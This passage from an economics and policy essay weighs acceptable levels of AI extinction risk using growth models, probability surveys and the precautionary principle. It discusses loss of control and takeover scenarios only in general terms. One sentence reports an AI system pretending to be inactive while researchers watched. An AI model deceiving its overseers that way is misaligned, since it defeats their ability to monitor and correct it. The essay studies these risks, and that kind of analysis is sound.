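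Jones also tries a version in which the danger continues for as long as people use the AI. The planner should keep running the AI while the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is greater than the value of a year of life, which starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the ratio is 10. At a *γ* of 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one in three chance of ending humanity. With a 2% yearly risk, the ratio is 5, and the planner shuts the AI down on the first day. Jones says the 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and nobody could tell them apart with present evidence.

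Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a much stricter answer from a similar model, in which AI raises growth to 30% a year but may kill everyone immediately. With a 3% discount rate and a curvature of 1.5, the acceptable risk is 0.28%. It rises to 45% with a curvature of 1 and falls to about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

They also calculate how much society should pay for safety if it can't stop AI. Even at a curvature of 1, it should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Because the economy in their model grows by 30% a year, this would leave people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been.

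Growiec and Prettner are much stricter than Jones because they place a higher value on life, even though they assume AI brings three times as much growth and prefer a curvature below 2. They set well-being to zero at bare subsistence and put today's consumption at roughly 47,000 times that level. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. At the $40,000 of yearly consumption that Jones uses, a year of life would be worth $17 million, more than the Department of Transportation's figure for a whole life.

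If we replace the 430 in their model with Jones's six and change nothing else, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. I would therefore not put a number like 0.28% into a regulation. Their broader finding holds up better, because even under the corrected model, AI would not be worth the risk at some of the probabilities of catastrophe that prominent researchers have given.

### Longer lives and the cost of delay

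Longer life is the one benefit in Jones's table that greatly raises the acceptable risk for people who put little value on extra wealth. In the last column, where AI also halves the death rate, *W* at a *γ* of 2 rises to 458, and the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. The ceiling on well-being limits the value of extra income but not the value of extra years of life.

This assumption could easily determine whether the risk is acceptable. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Both figures are too high for a planner who expects AI only to speed up growth, but well below the limit for one who expects it to double life expectancy.

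Growiec and Prettner answer that AI's dangers are far larger than the other extinction risks it might remove, such as asteroids and nuclear war. They are probably right, but their answer does not address Jones's point, which is about ordinary deaths from cancer and heart disease.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) bases his whole argument on the deaths of about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

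Without superintelligence, he gives the average person another 40 years. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If it adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33%.

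These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. A regulator would more likely be choosing between now and later, weighing the deaths that occur during the wait against the safety gained by waiting. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months, or 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. After eight months the risk would still be almost 19%.

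The eight-month delay depends on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, and a 40-year life expectancy then requires a chance of 1 in 40. In a population of eight billion, that is 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number he reports. Most people are young enough to be in little danger over the next few years, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the formula implies. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the same formula gives a delay of about eleven years. The best delay would be somewhat shorter, because people's risk of dying rises as they age.

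The harm from delay also depends on whether the medicine could be developed without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing from more limited AI, or from ordinary research, could make it sensible to wait as long as 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

Old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch, while young, healthy people have more time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours going faster, because the worst-off have less to lose and less time left.

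For many inputs, the best strategy in his models is to develop the technology quickly and then pause before full deployment for some months or a few years, while researchers can study the finished system. He does not present this as a policy recommendation. A badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or let so much unused computing power accumulate that progress is more abrupt when the pause ends.

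### The inputs behind the disagreement

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were:

| Calculation | Original answer | Change | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley: value of a $400 billion package | $646 billion | It cuts risk by 0.05 points instead of 0.1 | $323 billion |
| Jones: yearly spending on AI safety | 15.8% of GDP | The risk is 0.1% instead of 1% | Nothing |
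| Jones: acceptable risk, with *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | *γ* is 1.01 | 35% |
| Growiec and Prettner: acceptable risk | 0.28% | A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption instead of 430 | 16% |
| Bostrom: acceptable risk | 97% | Successful AI adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360 | 33% |
| Bostrom: best delay | 8 months | The yearly death rate is 0.8% instead of 2.5% | 11 years |

Deciding whose lives count can matter just as much. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, so a measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points for $1 trillion would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. In Jones's spending model, adding one future generation the size of the present population raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

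Bostrom's acceptable risk of 97% falls sharply if extinction also counts as a loss to people not yet born. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at its present size, and only people alive today would get the longer lives, the acceptable risk is about 12%, because a gain of 1,360 years per person has to be weighed against a possible loss of 10,000. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, the acceptable risk is about 0.14%.

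But concern for future people can justify accepting more risk if they would live longer too, because it then adds to the gain as well as the loss. Jones finds that when the planner hardly discounts the future, the acceptable risk for infinite income at a *γ* of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without medical progress, but rises from 30% to 91% if the death rate is halved.

Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk.

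All of these models use the probability of catastrophe as an input rather than deriving it. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that economists have taken for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Thompson argues that a superintelligence with a long-term interest in what humans produce might gain more by taxing or trading with them than by destroying them. If that is right, the probability of extinction should be lower, but life under such a ruler might be much worse than these models assume for survivors.

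## Unknown probabilities, extreme losses and irreversible harm

Every calculation in the previous section assumed a probability of catastrophe, and it isn't obvious that anyone can estimate one. Expected-value reasoning also gives odd results when the possible loss has no clear limit, and a simple version of it leaves out the value of waiting when a decision can't be reversed.

### Can a probability be unknown?

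In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty. A casino faces risk because it knows the odds on its roulette wheel, while a company launching an entirely new kind of product faces uncertainty because it has no record of similar cases from which to estimate the odds. Deep uncertainty is the current term for situations where no one can give well-founded probabilities. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave the examples of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time. Phillips-Robins quotes his view that for such events there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". War came two years later, and it is still hard to say what probability would have been right in 1937.

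Milton Friedman replied that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, whether or not they admit it. Someone who insists that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but takes the train anyway, must think the chance is small. The security rule in the earlier example broke even if the chance of an AI-assisted attack was 1 in 355 a year. By the same reasoning, a regulator who rejects the rule is acting as if the chance were lower.

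This inference assumes that the regulator maximises expected value. A regulator who follows maximin would adopt the rule at any probability, so the decision reveals nothing about what that regulator believes.

The Dutch book argument is meant to show that refusing to assign probabilities is irrational. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if Congress passes an AI law next year, and another pays $100 if it doesn't. If someone is willing to buy or sell the first at $30 and the second at $80, a bookmaker can sell them both for $110, and they will collect exactly $100. Their only protection is to make the two prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 1.

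Critics reject the premise that a rational person must take one side of every bet. Someone could pay at most $10 for the first ticket, sell it for at least $40, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against them, and their behaviour reveals only a range of probabilities, from 10% to 40%.

Phillips-Robins answers that policymakers can't refuse to bet, since doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but being forced to choose doesn't narrow the range of plausible probabilities. Suppose the regulator knows only that the yearly chance of an attack is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20. The break-even figure of 1 in 355 falls inside that range. Whatever the regulator decides will imply a probability on one side of 1 in 355, but that probability is inferred from the decision, so it can't have been a reason for it.

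The philosopher Jon Elster similarly argues that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that the biases that distort probability estimates also distort rules of thumb, so the remedy is to make better estimates. This is a good answer wherever more evidence is available.

### How far apart the AI estimates are

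Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe span almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20% and calls all such numbers wild guesses. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance of all humans dying within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure sounds scientific but is not based on data.

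Organised surveys narrow the range somewhat. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars. It brought concerned experts and sceptics together for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and questioned a larger panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It put similar questions to four leading AI models for *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

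| Respondents | Outcome | Median or group estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Middle 90% of answers: 0% to 70% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half: 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Top quarter: 1% or more |
| Concerned experts and sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% and 0.12% | |
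| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, by 2050 | 2% | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, by 2050 | 6% | 1.5% to 7.5% |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In an MIT study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But definitions can't explain the gap between the concerned experts and the sceptics. They answered the same question and worked together to find what divided them, and their estimates still differed by a factor of about 170.

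Language models' answers vary much less. Kauk asked 241 models the researchers' question, and the middle 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the agreement probably reflects what people have already written.

A regulator could reach opposite decisions depending on which of these figures it uses. With a curvature of 2 and no medical progress, Jones's planner would accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for faster growth. That planner would go ahead if it used the superforecasters' median estimate but not if it used the AI researchers'.

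### Should governments use the numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three possible grounds for such an estimate. Insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI to use in the same way. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid strike from physics and the frequency of small impacts, but no comparable theory connects AI progress to a loss of control. The remaining basis is the forecaster's own judgement, which a government might still trust if the forecaster had a good record.

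Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether their probabilities for rare events are accurate. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the noise would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, but that is still more than any human forecaster has made. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record for an entire career.

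They also argue, on political grounds, that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a forecaster's hunch gives the state no justification to offer the people burdened. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, though Tokson accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

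Tokson also thinks the risk can be estimated by breaking it into parts: whether AI will exceed human abilities, whether it will fail to share human goals, and whether that would lead to extinction. Each part has some precedent. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, one AI system learned to pretend it was inactive when researchers were watching, and species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans became dominant. But multiplying the probabilities also compounds their errors. If reasonable guesses for each part run from 10% to 50%, their product runs from 0.1% to 12.5%, so the regulator is about as uncertain as with the forecasters' estimates.

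Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts gave extinction or its equivalent a chance of at least 10%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share was between 37.8% and 51.4%, which is at best a bare majority.

Narayanan and Kapoor too are inconsistent when they write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, because that is a probability judgement about the same unprecedented event. They also want policies that are worth having even if the risk is negligible. Using that test in effect assumes the risk is low, because a policy could pass it and still be far too weak if the risk is 10%.

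Phillips-Robins wants a written argument alongside any such calculation and would use the numbers only as a sign of which direction to take. The break-in at Hugging Face could support such an argument because it shows how a loss of control might begin, though it doesn't establish whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer a policy of resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recommend screening orders for synthetic biology, rewarding people who report software flaws, and using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. These measures also work against attackers who have no AI, so the case for them hardly depends on a forecast. They argue that restricting the most capable models gains only a few months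 before open-weight models catch up.

This argument is persuasive for misuse but much less so for extinction, which would leave no one to recover. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they worry less about extinction because they expect people to remain in control of advanced AI. Many of the researchers in the table doubt that people will.

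### Losses without a floor

Even if people agree on the probability of a disaster, the expected loss may be impossible to calculate if the disaster could be arbitrarily bad. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that the expected loss is infinite under certain conditions, a result economists call the dismal theorem.

In a fat-tailed probability distribution, extreme outcomes are far more likely than a bell curve implies. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two distributions for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C.

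| Warming of at least | Bell curve | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 1 in 1.4 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 1 in 3 billion | 0.8% |

The two agree about moderate warming, for which there is some evidence, but differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C, for which there is almost none. Weitzman thinks fat tails are the usual result of ignorance. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide it is, and allowing for the chance that it is wider than the data suggest makes extreme outcomes more likely.

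An invented example shows how the infinity arises. Suppose well-being is −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This is Jones's formula for a curvature of 2, without the constant. Well-being is −1 today, −2 if consumption halves and −4 if it halves again, and it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster, and that the chance of it halving consumption exactly *n* times is proportional to 1/*n*³. That gives a 0.83% chance of one halving, 0.10% of two and 0.03% of three. The contribution of each outcome to the expected loss is its probability times its severity, so it is roughly proportional to

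2^*n* ÷ *n*³.

These contributions grow from the fourth halving onwards, because repeated doubling eventually grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Their sum is infinite, so society should give up almost all its consumption to remove a 1% risk. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, the contributions would shrink about fivefold each time. Their sum would be finite, and removing the risk would be worth about 1.2% of consumption.

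Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of distribution matters but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations don't meet. The economist Robert Pindyck objected in 2011 to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value has a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify just as much spending as a fat-tailed one.

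Weitzman also needs a limit to get a usable answer. He sets it with something like a value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. Extinction can't plausibly count as infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death for the sake of other things. But somebody has to choose the limit, and in the invented case the choice makes an enormous difference:

| Worst outcome allowed, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove the 1% risk |
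|---|---|
| 1/32 | 2% |
| About 1/1,000 | 7% |
| About 1/33,000 | 45% |
| About 1/1,000,000 | 93% |

Outcomes in which consumption falls below a thousandth of today's level have a combined chance of about 1 in 27,000, yet including them raises the answer from 7% to 93%. A thousandth of average American consumption is $56 a year, which nobody could live on. The lower rows therefore amount to different judgements of how bad it would be for everyone to die, rather than different degrees of poverty, and a regulator can't determine from economic data which judgement is right. Growiec and Prettner were so much stricter than Jones because of a similar difference in how they valued life.

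### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A finite limit can still be large enough to allow fanaticism, the problem that a tiny probability of a vast loss can outweigh everything else in an expected-value calculation.

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed extreme losses of unknown probability in connection with particle accelerators. Some scientists had suggested that an accelerator might produce a strangelet, a structure of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. Phillips-Robins reports Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of extinction as $600 trillion. At a 1 in 10 million chance, the expected cost would be $60 million, which the scientific benefits might well exceed. But if someone counts 10^16 future lives at $10 million each, extinction costs $10^23, and even a 1 in 10^15 chance has an expected cost of $100 million. Nobody could demonstrate that the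 risk is lower than that, so almost any suggestion of a disaster would be enough to stop the research.

This reasoning is hard to fault. A 99.999% chance of saving a million people is better than saving one person for certain. Now suppose we repeat the step, each time reducing the chance of success by 0.001% of its current value and multiplying the number of people by a million. Each step looks like an improvement, but after a million steps the chance of success is about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to reject one of the steps.

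Phillips-Robins thinks the practical answer is to be more sceptical of bigger claims. A claim that a programme will save ten lives may be plausible, while a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. In some statistical models, this effect is so strong that the expected value falls as the claimed payoff rises.

Another answer is to treat very small risks as zero, which the Supreme Court has allowed agencies to do in some circumstances. This approach works badly for repeated decisions. If an agency rounded the risk of each of the hundred model releases in the opening section down to zero, it would miss their combined risk.

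Narayanan and Kapoor compare the case for prioritising AI extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. The comparison fits only if the probability of extinction is tiny. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is not tiny, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. But the effect of a single regulation on that probability could be tiny. If a reporting rule lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it is worth $600,000 on Posner's minimum estimate and $100 trillion at the higher value. Whether the rule passes a cost-benefit test then depends almost entirely on a guess about its effect and on the value assigned to people who don't yet exist.

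### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to do something irreversible. Keeping a choice open has value, called option value, because later information can still affect the decision.

Suppose an open-weight model would bring $100 billion of benefits in each of two years but has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, releasing it at any point would cause $1,500 billion of irreversible harm. Researchers will know after one year whether it is dangerous.

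| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | $200 billion − 10% × $1,500 billion = $50 billion |
| Never release | 0 |
| Wait a year, then release only if safe | 90% × $100 billion = $90 billion |

An analyst who compares only the first two options would mistakenly recommend release. Waiting is better by $40 billion, even though it gives up a year of benefits. The analyst would reach this conclusion with the same expected-value reasoning by including waiting among the options.

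The advantage disappears if the company can recall the model before it does any harm. It could then release the model at once, collect the first year's benefits and withdraw it if the research went badly, for an expected value of $190 billion.

Waiting is also worth much less if the research is poor. If the researchers detect only half of dangerous models, the expected value of waiting falls to $20 billion and immediate release becomes the better choice. Waiting is better only if they detect more than about 71%. Someone who proposes a pause in AI development should therefore be able to say what people will learn during it, and should count the deaths that concern Bostrom against it.

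### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Regulators can phase in a technology rather than release it everywhere or hold it back completely. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that could raise productivity in many sectors but might turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. In this model, the best policy is gradual adoption, which usually starts slowly and speeds up as the fear of disaster recedes.

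A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology has a hidden danger and, if it does, a 30% chance each year that the danger is discovered. If no danger is discovered, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 14.9% after one year, 10.9% after two and 7.9% after three. In a sector where the harm would be ten times the benefit, adoption is worthwhile only when that chance is below 10%, so the sector should wait three years. A sector where the harm would be only twice the benefit can start much sooner.

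Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it is improving faster. This happens when the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Unregulated companies will adopt too quickly if they don't bear all the harm they cause. Regulating every sector the same way helps, but it generally isn't optimal because the possible damage differs between sectors.

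In their model, knowledge comes over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add that people also learn by using a technology on a larger scale, which is risky if they can't scale it back. The paper's model supports a cap on how fast a technology may expand, with regulators adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. A complete halt would prevent people from learning things they can only learn by using the technology.

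Gradual adoption protects people only if the danger can be detected while it is still small. That is a reasonable hope for fraud, faulty medical advice and many cyberattacks, but less so for loss of control, because three years without a serious incident with today's models may be little evidence that a much more capable successor is safe. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. If he is right, the first clear evidence of the danger could come too late to act on.

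## The precautionary principle and the worst-case rule

If clear evidence of a danger might come too late, regulators need a rule for acting without it, and the precautionary principle is one such rule. It emerged in West Germany in the 1970s in response to problems such as acid rain and North Sea pollution, and it now has more than twenty definitions, according to Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025). Some of these definitions would allow almost everything that others forbid.

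### Three versions of the principle

The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't specify what a regulator should do, and the words "cost-effective" leave room for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds weak versions sensible, and few people would disagree. For AI, Principle 15 rules out the argument that governments must wait until researchers agree on the probability of a catastrophe, but a regulator could accept that and still approve every model.

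The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists signed in Wisconsin in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causal link is not fully established. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the text doesn't mention the cost of the measures. It places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

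The most demanding version of the precautionary principle requires proof that an activity will do no harm. Testifying to a Senate committee about human cloning in 2002, Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, said that nobody should carry out an activity with an uncertain risk of significant damage until science shows that the damage "will not occur". No AI developer or vaccine maker could meet this standard. As Kaivanto points out, it is higher than the one a criminal court applies, because proof beyond reasonable doubt still leaves some chance of error.

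Lawyers have since extended the principle from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to the risk of extinction from AI and argues that states have an international obligation to regulate.

### Why maximin seems absurd

None of these texts explains how to choose between several options. Maximin does, and it needs no probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a simple case in which the numbers measure how good each outcome is:

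| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

Maximin selects A because its worst outcome is 6 and B's is 5. This gives up 8 points in Scenario 1 to gain 1 point in the other. If Scenario 1 has a 99% chance, A's expected value is 6.99, less than half of B's 14.9.

Applying maximin, the worst-case rule, to every risk would also be ruinously expensive. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with less severe hazards that are still very bad and may have a 90% chance of happening. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first possible catastrophe and have nothing left for the hazards it can confidently expect.

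Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of a loss. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under deep uncertainty, because it assumes that people know the chance of the loss is slight. He is right, but the objection applies again once a regulator knows even a little about the probability. If a regulator is sure that the chance of disaster lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin still ignores how small both numbers are.

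Minimax regret is another rule that doesn't use probabilities. The regulator compares each option's result with the best one available in the same scenario, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Option A could fall 8 points short and B only 1, so this rule selects B. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer it as a reading of the precautionary principle because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that one principle can't be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

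A regulator can also give bad outcomes extra weight without letting them decide everything. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that an aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than an aversion to unknown probabilities. A regulator can express an aversion to risk by replacing the chance of avoiding disaster with its square, which roughly doubles the weight of an unlikely disaster. If the hypothetical model from the opening section has a 1 in 3,000 chance of killing 100 million people, the expected loss is $333 billion. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the regulator could allow its release for $500 billion of benefits. With the extra weight, the loss counts as $667 billion, and the regulator should refuse.

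### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that maximin should apply only in special circumstances. He adapted his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin to defend principles of justice:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-maker cares little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst cases.
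- Those worst cases are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with what amounts to a choice between two boxes. One contains either $100 or a bullet, and the other contains either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds would be foolish to risk the bullet for an extra $50.

Loss of control fairly clearly meets the condition that reliable probabilities are lacking, given the range of estimates in the previous section. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can even list all the relevant outcomes. That makes maximin harder to use, because the rule compares worst cases, although extinction would be on anyone's list. For misuse, researchers can at least measure how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, so a regulator has some evidence about the probability. Sunstein believes that complete ignorance is rare in regulation and that officials can usually set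 some upper and lower limits on probabilities.

Extinction is unacceptable. But California's SB 53 also treats an incident that kills 51 people as catastrophic, and Americans accept about 40,000 road deaths a year. Gardiner's rule can therefore cover only the most extreme incidents that the law defines as catastrophic.

The requirement of realism is meant to rule out fantasies, but Gardiner sets no minimum probability. The philosopher David Resnik suggests that a threat is plausible when scientific arguments support it, even if it is very unlikely. By that standard, the break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that loss of control is a realistic threat. Someone who expects people to remain in control of advanced AI could still deny that there is a realistic path to extinction.

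### Is there little to gain from frontier AI?

The hardest condition to satisfy is that people care little about the gains they would forgo. Bommasani and colleagues list possible breakthroughs in agriculture, clean technology, education, medicine and transportation. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Bostrom argues for speed because of the deaths that a delay would allow, and someone with a fatal disease cares a great deal about a cure.

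A defender of maximin could answer that extra wealth adds little to the well-being of people who are already rich, as in Jones's model with a curvature of 2. A rich country might reasonably care little about becoming much richer. This argument holds for wealth but not for longer lives, since allowing for longer lives greatly raised the acceptable risk in the same model.

The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, however valuable the gain is in itself. Frontier AI then easily satisfies the condition, but only because this interpretation assumes what supporters of cost-benefit analysis deny.

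The size of the loss also depends on the precaution. A permanent ban would give up all the gains from frontier AI, while a one-year delay would give up one year of them. In the invented release decision, the $50 billion safeguard would remove the danger and leave nine-tenths of the gains. Gardiner's condition therefore supports safeguards and short delays much more strongly than a ban.

In Steel's summary, Gardiner's conditions also require the precaution to guarantee that the catastrophe won't happen. One country's ban can't guarantee this if a company elsewhere builds the same model. A country that gives up the gains may then face the worst case anyway, so it has not secured the minimum outcome that made maximin attractive.

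Steel mainly objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Many rules recommend a cheap measure that is certain to prevent a catastrophe, but their agreement doesn't help regulators decide on expensive measures that might not work. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also denies that Gardiner's rule captures people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a few practices from navigation capture them better. Gardiner's own examples show that it can be uncertain whether a case meets the conditions. He thought that genetically modified crops, as well as climate change, could meet them. Sunstein considers the crops example badly out of date, and points out that strict regulation might deprive very poor people of cheap food.

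### Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) distinguishes two reasons for caution. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, which is the value of waiting described in the previous section. When a harm could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case, a rule Sunstein calls the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle.

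In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) argues that the worst-case rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. He makes exceptions for cases such as fat-tailed risks and deep uncertainty, and for worst cases that are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support eliminating those anyway.

Sunstein thinks regulators facing deep uncertainty should compare how bad each option's worst case is and consider what they would lose by avoiding the worse one. Suppose that, compared with a ban, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or cost $10 million. Regulators following maximin would choose the ban. Sunstein would probably allow the technology, since a country can easily absorb a loss of $10 million. If the worst case were a million deaths, the ban would be much more attractive, even though the probabilities are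 unknown in both examples.

This amounts to a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It works well when one side of the comparison is small, but frontier AI may bring both enormous gains and enormous losses. Sunstein admits that no simple rule settles the hardest cases. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he accepts that society may adopt too many of them.

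Tokson defends maximin for AI but concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it impedes probably outweigh AI's harms. This concession is inconsistent with a strict maximin rule.

### The paralysis objection

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong versions of the principle is that they forbid every option. Releasing a powerful model could help someone build a weapon, but withholding it could leave a disease without a cure, and a strict law might move development to a country with weaker safeguards. If a threat of harm is enough to require precautions, the regulator must stop both the release and the regulation. Sunstein argues that people overlook this contradiction because they tend to concentrate on one danger at a time.

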